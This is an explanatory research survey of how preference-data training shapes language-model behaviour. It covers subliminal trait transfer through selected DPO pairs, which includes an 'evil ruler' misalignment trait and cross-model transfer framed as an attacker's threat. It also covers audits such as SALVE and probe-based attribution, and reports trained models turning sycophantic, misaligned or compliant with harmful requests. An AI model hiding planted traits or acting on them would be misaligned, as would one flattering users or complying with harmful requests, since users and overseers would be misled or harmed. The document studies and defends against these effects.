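Their explanation treats a language model as an enormous table of log-probabilities. Each row is a system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer places before a conversation. Each column is a user's prompt together with a possible response. They assume that every entry is roughly the dot product of two lists of numbers, one for the row and one for the column:

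log π(y | x, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(x, y),

where s is the system prompt. Lists of about 10,000 numbers capture most of the table's structure, according to Shetty (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, a lecture by one of the paper's authors. That is very few for a table with a row for every possible text. An earlier study of a range of modern language models found that the approximation improves steadily as the lists get longer, and that the structure is absent from untrained networks and develops during pretraining.

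If the approximation holds, adding an instruction changes the log-probability of every response by v · ψ(x, y), where v is φ(instruction) − φ(no instruction). An instruction to love owls therefore slightly changes the probability of answers about tax returns too. Aden-Ali and colleagues also assume that fine-tuning mostly changes φ(no instruction) and barely changes ψ. If training moves φ(no instruction) along v, the model will act as if someone had given it the instruction.

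### How weak correlations add up

A preference pair pushes the model along ψ(chosen) − ψ(rejected). If these differences all have length 1 and point in random directions in a 10,000-dimensional space, the cosine between a pair's direction and v is typically about ±0.01, which is far too small to notice.

If we keep the 25,000 pairs with the highest cosines out of 250,000 such pairs, their average cosine is only about 0.0175, so each pair still looks unrelated to owls. At the first step of DPO every pair has the same weight, so the overall push is proportional to the sum of the 25,000 directions. Their components along v add up to about 439, while the other components mostly cancel and leave a length of about 158. The cosine between the sum and v is 0.94. For 25,000 pairs picked at random, it would be around 0.01.

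In real pairs, the chosen answers differ systematically from the rejected ones. Most pairs favour helpful answers, for example, so a student learns helpfulness as well as the hidden trait.

### Logit-linear selection

To find pairs that point along v, Aden-Ali and colleagues use a method they call logit-linear selection (LLS). It gives each pair the score

[ log π(chosen | x, s) − log π(rejected | x, s) ] − [ log π(chosen | x) − log π(rejected | x) ].

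A pair's score is how much the instruction s strengthens the teacher's preference for the chosen response. Suppose the teacher assigns log-probabilities of −50 to the chosen answer about tax returns and −52 to the rejected one without the instruction, and −49.7 and −52.1 with it. The gap grows from 2 to 2.4, so the score is 0.4. LLS divides each score by the length of the responses and keeps the pairs with the highest results. The student then trains on these pairs with DPO and never sees the instruction.

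If the teacher is also the reference model, the score equals the difference between log-ratios in the DPO loss, with the instructed teacher in place of the model being trained. A model that followed the instruction "Act as if you love owls" would therefore fit the selected labels better than the reference model does, so the instruction is one of the rewards that the labels encode.

According to an informal version of a theorem in Shetty's lecture, if the student starts close to the teacher and the approximation holds, any model that nearly minimises the DPO loss on the selected pairs will shift its preferences in a direction that correlates with the effect of the instruction. The theorem doesn't predict how often the student will mention owls.

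The experiments used Tulu 2.5, a standard preference dataset for training helpful assistants. OLMo 2 7B Instruct scored the pairs, and the researchers kept the top tenth. They also removed pairs that were directly related to the trait:

| Instruction used for scoring | Pairs removed | Behaviour counted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Love a certain animal and bring it up in everything | All that mention the animal | Mentions of the animal in 1,000 answers to ten general questions |
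| Respond only in a certain language | All that are not entirely in English | Answers in that language to ten general questions |
| Be an evil ruler who wants to subordinate humanity | Any directly related to the instruction | Answers that an AI judge considers misaligned |

Students acquired all three kinds of trait. One student, trained on pairs selected for elephants, compared a large unexpected bill to an elephant in the bushes when explaining household budgeting. Another, asked how it would handle challenges to its authority as the ruler of a kingdom, recommended harsh punishment for dissent.

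According to the abstract of *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, the same selected pairs work on models with other architectures. Stanford's *Subliminal Effects* (2026), a set of reading-group slides, lists results on student models other than the teacher's own for the animal and evil-ruler traits, but only on the teacher's own model for the language trait. In the number experiments, by contrast, traits seldom passed between unrelated models. Transfer between models makes hidden traits in preference data a more practical threat, because an attacker doesn't need access to the model that will be trained on the data.

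LLS should also work on SFT examples, but Aden-Ali and colleagues expect it to work less well there. SFT examples tend to point towards what the dataset was built to teach, while the differences within preference pairs cover a wider range of directions.

### The problem for an auditor

Most audits look at examples one at a time, or give a small batch to a language model and ask what the batch would teach. Syla and Li (2026) explain in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, lecture notes on the paper, that such checks can mislead because the effect depends on the sum over the dataset. A feature-based forecast adds up the whole dataset, but it can miss a trait spread over many features that each barely change.

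An auditor who suspects a particular trait can write an instruction for it and calculate the LLS scores. This requires only log-probabilities, so it takes much less compute than training. But the auditor has to think of the trait first, and the scores don't always identify pairs that can be removed.

Blank and colleagues traced a rise in sycophancy to Dolci and tried to find the pairs responsible. They scored the half of Dolci written by two Qwen3 models, one large and one small, using an instruction to be sycophantic. With Olmo 3's training settings, students trained on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs were no more sycophantic than students trained on 25,000 random pairs, and removing the top 25,000 didn't reduce sycophancy. With settings from the LLS paper, the selected pairs had only a slightly larger effect than random ones. The same method worked on Tulu 2.5. Blank and colleagues conclude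 that in Dolci the signal is spread over the whole dataset, so no subset stands out.

Another method, which looks for pairs whose activations point in the direction of the behaviour, also failed. Removing 60,000 pairs it identified left the sycophancy in place. About 75,000 random pairs from the Qwen half were enough to make the model as sycophantic as the original, so a developer could delete more than 70% of Dolci without making the model less sycophantic.

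Changing where the responses come from worked better. DPO on only the half of Dolci that GPT-4.1 had judged, which has responses from many models, produced less than half of the full rise in sycophancy, as did SFT on Dolci's chosen responses. Six other losses that learn from chosen and rejected responses, including IPO and SimPO, made the model at least as sycophantic as DPO did, so switching to one of them is unlikely to help.

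### Why cautious settings may not help

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that a larger β can strengthen hidden traits, even though it keeps the model closer to the reference. They used LLS with the instruction "You really love owls." to select 15,000 pairs from SHP, a preference dataset built from Reddit, and then ran DPO on OLMo 2 1B. The students barely acquired the trait at β = 0.02, and acquired it more strongly at 0.16 than at 0.04.

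They also compared full training with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small, restricted update to them. Wherever the owl trait transferred, LoRA transferred it more strongly. The difference was even larger for SFT on number sequences from a teacher that favoured cats. A fully trained student named cats as its favourite animal 3% of the time, while one trained with the most restricted LoRA update did so 87% of the time.

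Feng and colleagues suggest that restrictions favour simple changes to the model, and that behaving as if it had been given one short instruction is a simple change. Without restrictions, the student can fit the pairs in more complicated ways that don't involve owls. Feng and colleagues expect more complex traits to need fewer restrictions, so the pattern may not hold for those traits.

They tuned the learning rate separately for each β and reported the run with the strongest trait among students that still wrote coherently. The comparison shows how strong the trait can get at each β, and a developer who raises β without changing anything else may see a smaller effect. Still, a dataset that was harmless in one run can't be assumed safe in another. The reweighting formula was found to be most reliable when β is large, but such runs can still produce hidden traits.

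### SALVE: putting the signal into words

An auditor who can't guess the trait needs a method that finds the instruction from the data. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) propose one, SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. It keeps the model's weights fixed and searches for the system prompt that makes the model fit the dataset best.

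The reasoning is simplest for SFT data that a teacher wrote under an instruction s*. If an untrained copy of the teacher has system prompt s, its average loss on such data is

constant + KL( teacher with s*, copy with s ).

The KL term is zero when s is the original instruction and, under mild conditions, only then. A perfect search with unlimited data would therefore recover the instruction. For pairs selected by LLS, Hu and colleagues prove that the original instruction minimises the DPO loss if each label is replaced with a probability based on the pair's score. They don't prove that it is the only prompt that does.

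Trying every possible prompt is impossible, so SALVE approximates the search in three steps:

1. It trains a soft prompt, which is a set of number lists that take the place of the system prompt's tokens. Gradient descent can adjust these numbers freely, although they don't correspond to words. For preference pairs, SALVE adjusts them to lower the DPO loss.
2. It asks the same model to state its system prompt, which turns the numbers into ordinary sentences.
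3. It builds the final prompt one sentence at a time. By default, it keeps four drafts, samples 16 possible next sentences for each, tests every extended draft as a real system prompt on 256 training examples, and keeps the four with the lowest loss.

Hu and colleagues first tested SALVE on SFT data, using number sequences that Qwen 2.5 7B wrote when instructed to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. Of 20 recovered prompts, 18 named the right animal. Given the recovered prompts, the model named the right animal 88% of the time, compared with 98% under the original instructions and 5% under Qwen's default prompt. With an earlier method that also puts soft prompts into words, 17 of 20 prompts named the right animal. Seven other search methods never produced a prompt that did, including one in which GPT-5.4-mini read examples from the dataset and proposed prompts over many rounds. GPT-5.4-mini's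 failure is further evidence that even a capable reader can miss such a signal.

For the DPO test, OLMo 2 1B scored 740,000 pairs from Tulu 2.5, and the researchers selected 25,000 to transmit sycophancy and another 25,000 to transmit misalignment. They confirmed that DPO on each set strengthened the intended trait in students. Then they ran SALVE three times on each set with each of five models, four of which were unrelated to OLMo 2 1B. To score a recovered prompt, they had a language model read it and predict five ways the tuned model's behaviour might have changed. A second model checked whether any of these matched the trait.

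For almost every model, at least one of the three runs produced a high-scoring prompt. On random pairs from the same dataset, SALVE nearly always returned generic prompts that scored close to zero. This control matters because an auditor who had the model write prompts and then looked for trouble could find it in any set of pairs.

The recovered prompts are still hard to read. One for misalignment described a malevolent AI whose only purpose was to cause suffering, which is close to the original instruction. One for sycophancy contained a promise to compliment the user and avoid saying anything negative about people, but also a warning about being judgmental about carbs. Someone who didn't know the trait would have to work out that the carbs were noise. Prompts from Qwen 2.5 7B switched into Chinese partway through. It would help to run SALVE several times with different models and look for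 what the prompts have in common. A single run that finds nothing is weak evidence that a dataset is clean.

Finding a trait also doesn't mean that a student will acquire it. In the SFT experiments, SALVE recovered the animal even for two Llama 3 models whose students hardly changed. Llama students acquired the trait when Hu and colleagues added 16 random tokens or emojis to the system prompt during training and testing, or trained only the model's input embeddings. SALVE can therefore reveal a trait that a student would not acquire in the planned run but would acquire in a different one.

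Hu and colleagues tested SALVE only on datasets built to contain a hidden effect. In an ordinary dataset, the prompt that best fits the pairs may just describe a helpful assistant that writes longer answers, because one prompt can express only the strongest effects. The sycophancy in Dolci would be a harder test, because nobody planted it and the same pairs also reflect many other differences between the two Qwen models.

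### Simulating training with average activations

Wang, Xu and colleagues describe a different method in *From Data to Behavior* (February 2026). They run the starting model on the training examples, record its activations at the last token of each, and average them at every layer. Then they ask the same model test questions, without training it, and add this average, multiplied by a scaling factor, to its activations while it answers. If the answers shift towards some trait, they predict that training will shift them the same way.

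All their tests used SFT. In four of the datasets, the examples seemed unrelated to a hidden preference. The table shows how often Qwen3 14B named the preferred animal, place or leader when asked for its favourite:

| Hidden preference | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
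| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. For Reagan, the forecast got the direction right, but the real change was seven times as large as predicted. For New York, it got the direction wrong. Training on ordinary data without the hidden preference also made the model almost stop naming New York, which it did only 0.8% of the time. The New York data may therefore have had a small effect in the expected direction, hidden by a much larger effect of fine-tuning in general. A method that only adds the data's average activations to an untrained model can't be expected to predict that larger effect.

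Forecasts of safety were less precise. On harmless instruction data with no safety topics, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 40.75% to 44.85%, but the forecast was 52.10%. The method correctly predicted that all four safety datasets would raise the rate, but not which would raise it most.

The scaling factor also makes the forecasts look better than they would be in practice. Wang and colleagues tried factors from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. If "best" means closest to the trained model, a forecaster could not have picked that factor before training. If it means the largest shift, the method will tend to predict an increase whatever the data contain.

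Forecasting is attractive mainly because it takes less compute than training. The panda forecast took about 450 seconds on one GPU, while training took about 2,500, and even four examples were enough to forecast the right direction for Reagan. But every example in these datasets carried the hidden preference. Most real datasets mix normal and biased examples, a case Wang and colleagues leave for future work.

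The forecaster also has to know which behaviour to test for, since a test about favourite animals would have revealed nothing about Reagan. The forecaster can use SALVE to find a candidate trait, then use the activation method to check whether the untrained model shifts towards it. To adapt the check to DPO, one could add the average difference between activations on chosen and rejected responses, but the results above don't show whether that would work.

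### When training on one value changes others

A dataset can have unexpected effects even when its purpose is obvious. Liu and colleagues, whose activation-based forecasts came up earlier, measured how much training on one value affects others. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. From six public preference datasets, including HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, they picked out pairs in which one response clearly followed a value better than the other. They found enough pairs for 49 of the values and built non-overlapping datasets of 4,000 pairs, one for each value.

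They then ran DPO separately for each of the 66 values on four base models of about 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each model had first learned to follow instructions from examples unrelated to those values. They also repeated the experiment with SFT on synthetic examples of each value.

To measure the effects, they used 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. An AI judge scored how well the model's actions followed each value. If a is a model's average score for some value before training and a′ is the score afterwards, the effect is

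(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises, and (a′ − a) / a if it falls.

A rise from 0.6 to 0.7 gives 0.25, because training has closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. A fall from 0.6 to 0.45 gives −0.25. Calculating this for each combination of the 49 trained values and 66 measured ones gives a table of 3,234 effects for each model and training method.

The forecasts use no information about the training data. The researchers represent each value as a vector and predict that training on one value will most strengthen the values whose vectors are most similar to its own. They tried five kinds of vector. The simplest is a text embedding of the value's written description. Another, the persona vector, is the difference between the model's average activations on responses that support the value and on responses that oppose it.

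The correlations given earlier, 0.45 for the best activation-based forecast and 0.05 for description embeddings, cover all models and both training methods but exclude the effect of training for a value on that same value. The same text embedding model gave much better forecasts from example responses than from descriptions. A developer therefore can't tell from the names of two values whether training on one will affect the other. Two values can sound alike but lead to different behaviour, or sound unrelated but both make a model more cautious.

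A correlation of 0.45 is useful but leaves a lot unexplained. If the forecasts and effects both follow bell curves, someone who uses the forecasts to pick the larger of two side effects will be right about 65% of the time. With descriptions, they will be right 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

Liu and colleagues also calculated a ceiling of 0.89 for forecasts of this kind, which would correspond to about 86%. The ceiling is below 1 because similarity is the same in both directions, while the effects of training may differ. For example, training for caution might make a model much less helpful, while training for helpfulness makes it only slightly less cautious. No single similarity score can match both effects. To estimate how much this limits the forecasts, they averaged the effects in the two directions and correlated the result with the original table.

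Most of the gap between 0.45 and 0.89 therefore isn't due to asymmetry. Much of it must come from interactions between values that the vectors don't capture, or from noise in the measured effects. The ceiling can't be used to separate these two causes, because the averaged table contains the same noise as the original. Even a table of random numbers would correlate at about 0.7 with its averaged version, since each number makes up half of its own average. Better vectors could probably improve on 0.45, but a forecaster shouldn't expect them to reach 0.89.

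A developer can use these forecasts to decide which side effects to test for first, but not to rule any out, because a value that ranks low may still change a lot. Real datasets are harder to forecast than these, since they reward many values at once and rarely separate them as cleanly. Pilot runs can show behaviour in new areas that similarity scores miss.

The vectors were also useful when Liu and colleagues trained for several values together. They ran DPO on Qwen3 8B for 64 random sets of six values. They then added a message to the model's side of the conversation that violated one of the values, and checked whether the model returned to its values afterwards. Models trained on sets with more similar persona vectors recovered more reliably, with a correlation of 0.43. The correlation was 0.12 with description embeddings, and could have been due to chance. The similarities between persona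 vectors were much the same across base models, with an average correlation of 0.84, so a developer could use a smaller model to estimate roughly which values are compatible before training a larger one.

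## Running a pilot, measuring the result and tracing the errors

The forecasts described so far rest on guesses about which reward the tuned model will learn. Developers who can run some training can replace many of these guesses with measurements. Training a reward model on the same pairs takes the least compute. A short DPO run takes more but is closer to the real tune, and several runs can show how far a change in behaviour will spread.

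### Questioning a reward model

A reward model can score any response, including kinds that never appear in the dataset. To measure how much it rewards bullet points, a developer can take a few hundred answers from the starting model, have another model rewrite each one with bullet points and the same content, and average the change in score. The same experiment works for accuracy and length. If the labels don't determine how much weight each of those two should get, the results show how much this reward model gives them. Training a second reward model from a different base network shows whether it would weight them differently.

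The developer can then put the scores into the reweighting formula, but errors in the scores distort the prediction more when β is small. If the reward model scores two answers 1 point apart and the true gap is 1.2, the predicted odds between them are wrong by a factor of 1.2 at β = 1 and by a factor of 7.4 at β = 0.1.

A DPO-tuned model may also learn a different reward than an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto et al., 2024) compares the two kinds of model, trained on three datasets and starting from three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of experiments, so neither had a clear advantage. On pairs from other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of experiments. The DPO model's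 implicit reward lost 3% in accuracy on average and 7% at most.

Even a gap of this size affected later training. Lin and colleagues used each kind of reward to label new responses for two more rounds of DPO on Gemma 2B. The model's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward, but only to 11.1% with the implicit one.

A recent benchmark suggests that the gap persists. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) generated four answers to each request in different styles, then rewrote the request so that only one of them suited it. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits a request for a precise legal definition, while a casual, wordy one suits a request for a talk to teenagers. The reward model from the Tülu 3 project picked the better of two answers 62.7% of the time. The implicit reward of the project's DPO model, which comes from the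 same Llama network, was right 55.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

### Why wording matters more in DPO

Razin and colleagues found an extreme case when comparing explicit and implicit reward models. They asked models whether they agreed with various statements, using four handwritten ways of agreeing as the chosen responses and four ways of disagreeing as the rejected ones. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank these perfectly. When the responses were paraphrased, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit ones, trained with DPO, ranked only about 2% correctly, which means they almost always preferred the disagreement.

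Different wordings of an answer share a fixed total probability. If training makes one way of agreeing more likely, it takes probability from the other things the model could write at that point, including other ways of agreeing. Making one way of disagreeing less likely similarly frees probability for other ways of disagreeing.

An explicit reward model has no such competition because its scores don't have to sum to anything. If we hold the network's internal summaries of text fixed, one training step changes the score of a new response in proportion to

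h(new) · ( h(chosen) − h(rejected) ),

where h is the summary of a prompt and response together. A paraphrase has a similar summary, so its score moves the same way. For an implicit reward, the corresponding formula compares the two responses token by token. Its terms can turn negative when the tokens differ but each would have been likely in the other's place. With one-token responses and fixed summaries, Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model never gets beyond 50% accuracy on tokens it hasn't seen in training.

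Real data contain thousands of ways of agreeing, so a dataset with only eight distinct responses exaggerates the problem. Still, a forecaster who relies on a reward model is most likely to be wrong about how evenly DPO will spread a preference over different phrasings. For example, the reward model may give every polite refusal a low score, even though DPO will mainly suppress the stock phrases that occur in the data.

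### A small DPO run

A pilot run depends on wording in the same way as the full run, so it predicts such effects better. The developer runs DPO on a random sample of the pairs, with the starting model, loss and β planned for the full run, then calculates β log(π/π₀) for any response of interest. Each response takes one pass through each of the two models, so scoring thousands of them is practical. Scoring the rewritten answers from the reward-model experiment shows where the two kinds of reward disagree.

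The developer also has to sample from the pilot model because, as the Hamiltonian cycle experiment showed, a model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them. Razin and colleagues prove that DPO doesn't have to teach both, contrary to some researchers' suggestion that implicit rewards generalise poorly because it must. An implicit reward can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin of δ while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β), which is about 2.7 when δ and β are both 1. If refusals are the correct answers, a model that refuses one harmful request in a thousand could learn to rank every refusal above every compliant answer and still refuse fewer than three in a thousand.

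Detecting a small change takes a large sample. To tell a refusal rate of 12% from one of 10% with reasonable confidence, a developer needs about 2,000 responses from each model. Effects on rare kinds of prompt are even harder to measure, because a small sample of the preference data may contain too few pairs with those prompts to change the pilot model noticeably. Adding more of those pairs would make the effect easier to see, but it would also change the data mixture whose effects the developer is trying to predict.

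For broad behaviours, a pilot can be much smaller than the full run, as the sycophancy experiments on random parts of Dolci showed. But a pilot that stops early can't reveal a decline that begins later in training. Repeating the pilot with a different random seed shows how much of a measured change is due to chance.

### From the training prompts to other prompts

Developers can easily measure a pilot model's behaviour on prompts like those in the dataset, but users will ask about other things. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that the rate of a behaviour on one subject often predicts its rate on another. They used SFT to teach five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters either to give unsafe advice or to be sycophantic. Each training set covered one subject, such as medicine or extreme sports. They varied the learning rate, amount of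 data and other settings, then measured how often each model showed the behaviour on its training subject and on others, such as home repair.

The relationship is close to a straight line once we convert each rate into a position on a bell curve. Let z be the number of standard deviations from the centre below which that share of the curve lies, so that 16%, 50% and 84% become about −1, 0 and 1. Then

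z(other subject) ≈ a + b × z(training subject).

The intercept a and slope b depend on the pair of subjects. If a is −0.5 and b is 0.6, a model that gives unsafe advice on 50% of medical questions would do so on about 31% of repair questions. If its rate on medical questions were 84%, its rate on repair questions would be about 54%.

When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted one line to all five models together, R² was at least 0.9 for each of the 14 pairs of subjects in their main comparison. A developer needs to know how well such a line works for a model that didn't help to fit it. They tested this by leaving out one model at a time, over 18 pairs of subjects:

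| | Unsafe advice | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Median R² when fitting each model separately | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Median R² for a model left out of the fit | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Median R² when leaving out a whole model family | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Typical error for a model left out of the fit | 10.1 points | 9.9 points |
| Tests where the line did worse than the model's own average | 7 of 50 | 0 of 40 |

An error of 10 points is small if the question is whether unsafe advice will spread at all, but large if the developer will accept a rate of at most 2%. The fit was worst for Olmo 3 7B. When models were trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, Olmo's slope was 0.16, while the others ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. When the test subject was cooking, the line fitted to the other four models predicted Olmo's rates with an R² of −6.81 and a typical error of 14.3 points. The R² is so low partly because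 Olmo's rates on cooking hardly varied.

The rates also depend on the judge. The main judge's instructions gave an unsafe rate of 25.4% on 547,156 answers, while instructions from an earlier study gave 4.3% on the same answers. The straight-line pattern appeared either way, but a line fitted to one judge's rates can't be used with another's.

Most training settings moved models along the line relating a trait's frequency on the training subject to its frequency on other subjects, without changing the line's slope. A lower learning rate, for example, reduced unsafe advice on other subjects mainly by reducing it on the training subject. Updating only the last three layers changed the slope for unsafe advice. Mukherjee and colleagues matched these models with ones that had updated only the first three layers, so that both gave unsafe advice equally often on the training subject, and at least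 half the time. The median difference in unsafe advice on other subjects was 28 points. The choice of layers made little difference to sycophancy, which appeared about as often on other subjects as on the training subject.

These experiments all used SFT on examples that clearly showed the trait. Preference pairs often differ only slightly in a trait and reward many other things too, so these slopes can't be assumed to hold for DPO. A developer could fit a new line to several DPO pilots, each with a different learning rate or number of steps. Two runs determine a line, and testing it takes at least one more. To predict the full run's behaviour on other subjects, the developer would also have to forecast its rate on the training prompts or measure it partway through the run.

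### Tracing a failure in OLMo 2

When a finished model does something unexpected, developers can look for the preference pairs that caused it. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri did this for OLMo 2 7B in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026). DPO had made the model comply with harmful requests when they included an instruction about format. The SFT model and the DPO model both refused every time when asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the request added "no more than 50 words", the SFT model still refused every time, but the DPO model complied in 95 of 100 attempts. The researchers found the same pattern across 120 requests from a collection of real conversations, and a stronger effect in OLMo 2 32B.

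The dataset had about 378,000 pairs. For each prompt, several models from a pool of 20 wrote responses, and GPT-4o graded them. The response with the highest grade became the chosen response, and one picked at random from the rest became the rejected response.

To find the pairs behind the behaviour, the researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They had Grok 4 write 8,000 harmful requests and added formatting instructions. They kept the 150 on which only the DPO model, and only with the instruction, gave a harmful answer.
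2. They ran the DPO model's answer and the SFT model's refusal through the SFT model, and subtracted the average activations on the refusal from those on the answer.
3. They averaged these 150 differences to get a single direction, which they call a probe.
4. For each preference pair, they subtracted the SFT model's activations on the rejected response from those on the chosen one, and ranked the pairs by the cosine between this difference and the probe.

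As a check, they added the probe to the SFT model's activations while it answered. The model then complied with harmful requests much more often, but only when the requests included a formatting instruction.

In the highest-ranked pairs, the chosen response complied with a crude or harmful request and the rejected one refused. The researchers then changed the data in three ways, each time running DPO again from the SFT model:

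| Change to the dataset | Fall in harmful responses | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
| Swap the labels of those pairs | 78% | The same, and a slightly lower mathematics score |
| Remove all pairs with a response from any of four source models | 84% | No significant change in mathematics |

These results are good evidence that the pairs helped to cause the behaviour, because the researchers changed only the data and the behaviour fell. Removing pairs at random served as a control. Swapping a pair's labels trains the model on the opposite preference instead of just removing the original one, but this reduced the behaviour only modestly more. Some of the behaviour probably came from pairs lower in the ranking, or from the way the network generalised.

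The 84% is harder to interpret. The 30,000 pairs are 8% of the dataset, but if the 20 models had contributed equally, removing four of them would delete about 37%. The researchers also ranked the models in several ways, and each method picked a different set of four. The set that worked best came from a variant of the probe that scores a pair by its closest match among the 150 differences, and a developer couldn't have known beforehand to remove that set.

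Goodfire also compared the probe with two other ways of ranking the pairs. One used GPT-5-mini to rate how much more toxic the chosen response was than the rejected one. The other, a gradient method, compared the direction in which each pair pushes the model's parameters with the direction that produces the behaviour. Both did better than the probe when the researchers removed only a few pairs, but worse when they removed 30,000. Once the probe was built, ranking the dataset with it cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for GPT-5-mini.

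### Pairs that taught the opposite

Many pairs in the same dataset rewarded refusing. In the lowest-ranked pairs, the chosen response refused and the rejected one complied. Not all of these refusals were sensible, since one was to a request for a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme.

The researchers saw the same split when they grouped random training pairs and random user prompts by similarity, without looking for any particular behaviour. Two groups of pairs matched harmful requests that the SFT model had refused and the DPO model had answered. The chosen responses complied in one group and refused in the other. The second group therefore favoured the opposite of what the model learned, and a forecaster who had read only those pairs would have predicted a safer model.

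Counting both groups might not have helped, because opposite preferences can cancel out in a forecast even when the model learns both, as with the mixed datasets in the third section. OLMo 2 may have learned both preferences and applied them to different kinds of requests, since it still refused the plain versions of the test requests. That can't be the whole explanation, because in the grouping experiment it also answered some harmful requests that had no formatting instruction.

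Tracing a change to the training data is therefore much easier than predicting it. The researchers could build the probe only because they had the finished DPO model and already knew what it did wrong. If DPO had made the model refuse more often, a probe for that change would have pointed roughly the other way and ranked the refusal pairs highest. The dataset contained pairs that could explain either outcome, and the researchers learned which one occurred only by training the model.

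Research on SFT shows that errors can also be hard to trace by reading the training data. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of harmful career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to a broad set of test questions were misaligned. They estimated each example's influence from gradients, then removed a fifth of the data and retrained, with 12 runs for each condition. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55% and removing a random fifth hardly changed it. All the examples gave bad advice, so someone reading them could easily have expected them to matter equally.

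The influential examples also differed between models. Rankings of examples by influence had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85 between two training runs of the same model. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for a dataset of bad car advice, and some were negative for career and education advice. Paulo and colleagues found that influential examples tended to be more confident and more clearly wrong, but selecting examples by such qualities had less effect than selecting them by influence. They have no convincing explanation of what makes an example influential, and without one it's hard to predict which examples in a new dataset will matter.

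Developers can still use attribution to prepare for the next run. Before training, they can use a probe for a known failure to rank the pairs in a new dataset. They can also compare a pilot model with its starting model, build probes from the differences and search the full dataset for matching pairs. But finding few matches doesn't prove that the dataset is safe. Bhalla and colleagues used a probe for sycophancy on Dolci and found few clear examples outside the physics cluster, even though DPO on Dolci makes models much more likely to give in to objections.

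### Planting a trait and removing it

An experiment can also add a known cause and check for its effect. Bhalla and colleagues planted five traits in Dolci, one at a time: bringing up goblins, cheerfulness, avoiding conflict, formality and overconfidence. They rewrote the responses to 5% of the SFT prompts to show the trait, and for 5% of the DPO prompts they made new pairs in which the chosen response showed it and the rejected one was neutral. They altered the SFT data too because DPO can hardly teach a behaviour that the starting model almost never produces, as the reweighting formula implies. The traits spread well beyond the altered prompts. In the goblin experiment, half of the model's answers to standard benchmark questions discussed goblins.

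The researchers then repeated DPO on the altered pairs, using methods meant to stop the model from learning the trait. They describe these methods as *explaining away* part of the reward. If something else already accounts for a trait's link to the labels, the model doesn't need to change to fit that link.

- **Filtering** removes the pairs, or just the tokens, that show the trait.
- **Reward shaping** subtracts a score for the trait from the reward. The new reward is r − λs, where s measures how strongly a response shows the trait and λ sets the size of the correction. In the three-response example from the first section, subtracting the 1 point that judges gave for bullet points would return response B from 62% to the intended 38%.
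- **Steering** adds a direction for the trait to the model's activations during training, so that responses with the trait are already likely. The developer removes it afterwards.
- **Inoculation prompting** adds an instruction that asks for the trait during training. The model can then treat the trait as a result of the instruction, which is absent when people use the model.

All four methods substantially reduced the planted traits. Token filtering was less reliable for broad traits such as cheerfulness, which aren't tied to particular words, than for mentions of goblins. However, this was an easy test because the researchers knew which traits they had planted and had clean examples for building a detector.

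### Removing what Dolci taught by itself

The results were more mixed for behaviours already present in Dolci. Bhalla and colleagues targeted one kind of formatting at a time, such as bold text, tables or emojis, and counted all of them in the model's answers. Token filtering and reward shaping worked best, often returning formatting to about its frequency before DPO with little loss of accuracy on benchmarks. But targeting one kind usually reduced the others too, so a developer who wants less bold text may also lose some useful tables. Detectors built from SAE features were more selective but removed less formatting overall.

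The researchers tried to restore safeguards in the four models where DPO had weakened refusals of harmful requests. Reward shaping was the only method that increased these refusals fairly consistently while keeping refusals of harmless requests low. Increasing λ could make a model safer than it had been before DPO, which filtering can't do because it only prevents changes the data would have caused. Inoculation prompting had worked on the planted traits but gave no consistent improvement here, so the researchers dropped it.

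The researchers first applied steering to the chosen responses, but training partly cancelled it out and left the model less responsive to the refusal direction than before. Steering on the rejected responses worked better. Many of those were refusals, and steering made them more likely, so training did less to discourage refusals.

The behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt were the hardest to remove. DPO had increased four of them: flattery about physics, crude fan fiction, invented links and the ability to recognise which benchmark a question came from. For each behaviour, the researchers reported whichever intervention worked best. All four became less common on average, but only the drop in invented links was statistically significant. Because the researchers picked the best of several methods after seeing the results, a developer should expect a smaller effect from a single attempt.

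General sycophancy was also hard to reduce. A stronger correction only returned it to about its level before DPO, and strengthening the correction further mainly reduced benchmark accuracy. By contrast, the researchers could easily make the model more playful, and they had a clear direction for that trait in its activations. They suggest that interventions fail when the preference pairs contain too little information about a behaviour to separate it from related ones.

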